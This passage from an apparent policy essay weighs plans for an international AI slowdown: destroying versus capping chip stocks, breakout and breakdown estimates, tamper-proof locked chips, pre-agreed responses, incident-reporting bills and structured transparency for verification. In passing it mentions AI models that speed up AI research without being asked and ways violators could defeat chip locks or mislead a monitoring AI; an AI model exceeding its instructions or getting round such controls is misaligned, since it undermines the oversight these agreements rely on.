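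A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario described a plan in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing chips, the most advanced factories, and the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the engineers so that their shared experience was lost. The reader estimated that a country would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again. If that is right, breakout would take longer than any response could need, and satellites would probably detect the new factories long before they produced a chip.

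The estimate applies only to a party that gave up all its chips. Because a party might hide some, the plan describes a hypothetical covert project in 2040 that has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient during the ban and is a few years from automating AI research.

The reader answered that chips probably fail after about five years and that a covert project could not replace them. He put the chance that spies would find such a project above 70%, and expected governments that had blown up their own factories to bomb it. Even if the project succeeded in building an AI, that AI would have to build an industry that others would notice, whereas under Plan A it could take over some of the world's many data centres and robots. Growing the stock of chips therefore shortens D as well as breakout time. The authors conceded that they did not find it obvious which plan was better.

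The two plans also differ in cost. Dismantling would wipe out the value of the chip industry and take advanced chips away from everyone who uses them for other purposes. The advocate of dismantling estimated that announcing Plan A would cause a stock-market fall 30–50% as large as dismantling would, because investors would not know whether the initial pause would end. One of the authors expected a smaller fall, since investors would also see a good chance of growth resuming.

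A plan between these positions would have governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. One supporter expected it to gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, and a co-author of Plan A ranked it among about five plans that can compete with his own. Davidson leans towards starting with something similar, a ban on new chips and new chip factories, with capabilities growing slowly through better software. His main argument is that governments could easily reverse this choice later. If software progress proved too dangerous, they could build more data centres, although this would take time. If they built the data centres first and then found that they could not reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade the owners to give them up.

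Software progress leaks, though. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing the software for special chips so that it runs badly on anyone else's. His version of the plan would also rely earlier on models whose reasoning people can't read. He is not sure which version is safer, and thinks the people proposing the plan aren't either.

### How likely is a breakdown?

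The chip stock matters only if the deal fails. One of Plan A's authors estimated about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade seriously in its first ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure as roughly 48%. Another author estimated around a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the participants, or come close enough to force them to act. Both estimates are personal judgements about a kind of agreement that has never existed.

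If the risk of breakdown were constant, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about 7% a year. A deal that started in 2030 would have a 19% chance of failing before 2033. The remaining 31 percentage points would fall in years when the world had at least 100 times as many chips as in 2030. This strengthens Davidson's objection, because most of the risk would come after the chips had accumulated.

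The two risks overlap because a deal can break down when a covert project is discovered. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 40%. If every case of overtaking also counted as a breakdown, it would be 50%. The author who gave the 20% estimate considers being overtaken slightly worse than a breakdown, but thinks breakdown is the larger danger overall because it is much more likely.

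The same author expects a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well and events follow the scenario. He gives 50% for a ten-year slowdown that simply caps computing power, and 20% for no slowdown at all. The gap between 95% and 50% comes from his confidence in safety research and well-judged rules, so a reader who doubts that governments would judge well would expect a smaller gap. Friedman raises a similar objection. He says Plan A's authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and he thinks a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

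### Chips that refuse forbidden work

AI chips could be built to prevent violations, which inspectors can only report. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes AI chips that share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor checks the chip's work against the agreed rules. It can certify to outsiders what the chip has done and stop the chip from breaking the rules. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device disables itself.

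With locked chips, the breakout time at a declared data centre includes the time needed to defeat the locks. Suppose that freeing one chip takes a technician two hours. A team of 500 working eight-hour days would need 100 days to free 200,000 chips, which is longer than Grok 4's 72-day run. But if the team found a software flaw that let it unlock every chip remotely, it would avoid that delay. The locks may therefore add months or nothing, so their effect is hard to express as a number of days.

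The two governments would first have to trust the locks. Commercial security features are usually too weak for this purpose, since chip makers rush their products to market. A government might also fear a hidden weakness, like the one many people suspect America's National Security Agency planted in an encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could design a new device together and justify each choice to the other. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs disagreed. This might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc make the only processor for the other's chips, since that bloc could later restrict the chips in unexpected ways.

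Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. They might thoroughly examine one finished device in a thousand, which by the sampling formula used earlier would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They would almost certainly catch a batch of 20,000, enough chips to secretly repeat Grok 4's training run in two years. But stealing a powerful model's weights may take only one compromised device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of choosing it.

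The locks would not affect chips made without them. Governments would need to register older AI chips and stop anyone from gathering them in an unregistered data centre. Aarne and Petrie think the parties could exempt consumer graphics cards, at least until better algorithms make the cards dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie judge whether the locks are worth the trouble by comparing how much the first party to break each agreement would gain. If an agreement only verifies compliance, and the other parties need three days to see a violation and two weeks to restart, the first defector gets a 17-day lead. That lead is worth little if a decisive advantage takes a year to build. By their analysis, verification alone fails only when a party could carry out a decisive act within hours, which is the situation Davidson calculates for 2040. Two governments that kept their chip stock at its 2030 level might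 therefore manage with good monitoring, but two that followed Plan A would also need locks or bombs.

Locks also restrict the government that complies. If the rules on the chips can change only with both governments' consent, one government could secretly defeat its own locks while its rival remains unable to restart. The agreement would therefore have to specify in advance when the other side's chips unlock. Aarne and Petrie consider baseline rules for chips to fall back on when governments can't agree on an update. Each government would have an incentive to cause a disagreement if the baseline allowed everything, and a veto over the other's data centres if it forbade everything.

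### Settling the response in advance

In the earlier example of an eight-week breakout, the response took effect just as the breakout ended. If the parties had already agreed what counted as proof and what would follow, they might have confirmed the breakout and decided on a response in one week instead of five, leaving four weeks to spare.

The JCPOA had a prepared response of this kind. Any remaining party could start the restoration of UN sanctions, and neither Russia nor China could veto it. This shortened the time needed to act after a decision, but the Europeans still waited more than six years before deciding to use it. A trigger that starts the response automatically would remove this delay, but it would also respond to false alarms.

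Responses would do less harm if governments could reverse them. If a meter showed an unexplained gap for a week, the agreement could require an automatic suspension of the suspect site's rented chips for a few days while inspectors travelled there. Similarly, the rival could withhold Plan A's "continue" messages for a day without destroying anything. Sanctions and the destruction of data centres could still require a decision by governments. This would partly answer the complaint that Plan A has no steps between an argument and ruin, though a rival might still suspend chips to harass a competitor.

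Preparation can also speed up a restart. After the United States was slow to resume atmospheric nuclear testing in 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 test ban on condition that the country stayed able to resume promptly. The military kept a base on Johnston Atoll ready for this purpose for decades. An AI counterpart would be a trained team with reserved chips, legal authority and regular exercises. In Gan's main example, cutting the restart time from two months to nothing makes the agreement last eight months longer. But a country that can restart overnight can also break out overnight, so its rival would need faster detection in return.

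Governments could prepare much of this before any international agreement exists. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) propose that the US government define in advance the point at which automated AI research would become dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move its resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. They argue that this would be impossible without preparation, and that an unprepared government might react to a crisis with a crude measure such as a broad ban on new data centres.

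Their proposals must pass five tests, including that little is lost if the danger never appears and that more cautious companies and countries aren't put at a disadvantage. This caution means nothing in the list would stop a determined developer. They aren't certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, and they want its science published voluntarily, with the law requiring disclosure only of information about risks.

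Two bills before Congress would also shorten the detection delay inside the United States. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, covers internal models that speed up AI research without anyone asking them to. A 72-hour rule would have shortened the month OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about its agent, but not the two months before OpenAI found out.

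### Making a lead worth less

IFP also wants faster work on technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. These could lengthen D, the time it takes a violator's new model to do decisive damage. In the earlier example of a four-week breakout, the response arrives three weeks after the violator has its new model, which is too late if D is two weeks. If better defences raised D to ten weeks, the other parties would have seven weeks to spare without any change to inspections or breakout time.

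K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, has made a broader version of this case. He expects advanced AI to make design and production so much faster that countries could build defences on a scale that is impractical today. Countries that could survive a surprise would depend much less on early warning and have less reason to attack first. But a rival can't easily tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, so Drexler proposes structured transparency.

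In a 2020 paper, Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Drexler and others used this term for arrangements that let people use information only for an agreed purpose. Ordinary sharing doesn't ensure this, because anyone who receives a copy can use it for other purposes. They list five abilities that such an arrangement needs, and the table applies them to a weekly check that no training run has exceeded a limit.

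| Ability | In the weekly check |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | A sealed computer reads the data centre's logs, and no inspector sees them |
| Input verification | Recording devices sign the logs, so the operator can't forge them |
| Output verification | Both governments can confirm which program the computer ran |
| Output privacy | Only "yes" or "no" leaves the computer |
| Flow governance | Neither government can change the question alone |

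A sealed computer that reported only "yes" or "no" each hour would ease the conflict between detecting breakout quickly and protecting industrial secrets, because an hourly "no" reveals almost nothing about a laboratory's work, while an hourly power reading reveals more. An AI system inside the sealed computer could also handle questions that need judgement. For example, it might read the plans of a weapons factory, report only whether the factory's products could strike another country, and then erase everything.

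The equipment for this doesn't exist yet, and both governments would have to trust the AI system that makes the judgement. A violator would try to mislead it, using software of its own. A government could also accept such a system and then weaken it once the monitoring was in place. The critic who thought Plan A had too few decision procedures had the same fear about the plan's effect on ordinary people. The plan gives governments physical access to nearly all AI use, and it promises full privacy for only 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer computing, out of as many as 100 billion. He saw nothing that would force either government to keep even that promise. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share.

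Large defences can make rivals fear an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty, partly because each feared that a protected rival might be more willing to strike first. Inspectors could not remove this fear by confirming that an interceptor is only an interceptor, because the danger comes from combining it with weapons the country already has. The side that finished its defences first could also attack more safely until the other caught up, so the two sides would have to build at a similar pace and check each other's progress.

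Some defences also take much longer to build than others. A company can install a software patch within hours once it's written, but a hospital system needs years to replace old machines, and a city needs years to fit its buildings with filters against airborne disease. An attacker needs only one gap, and part of the worry about a breakout is that a much more capable system would find attacks that defenders hadn't imagined and so hadn't prepared for. The case for investing in defence is strongest for known dangers such as hacking and familiar diseases, where models only slightly behind the frontier can help build the defences.
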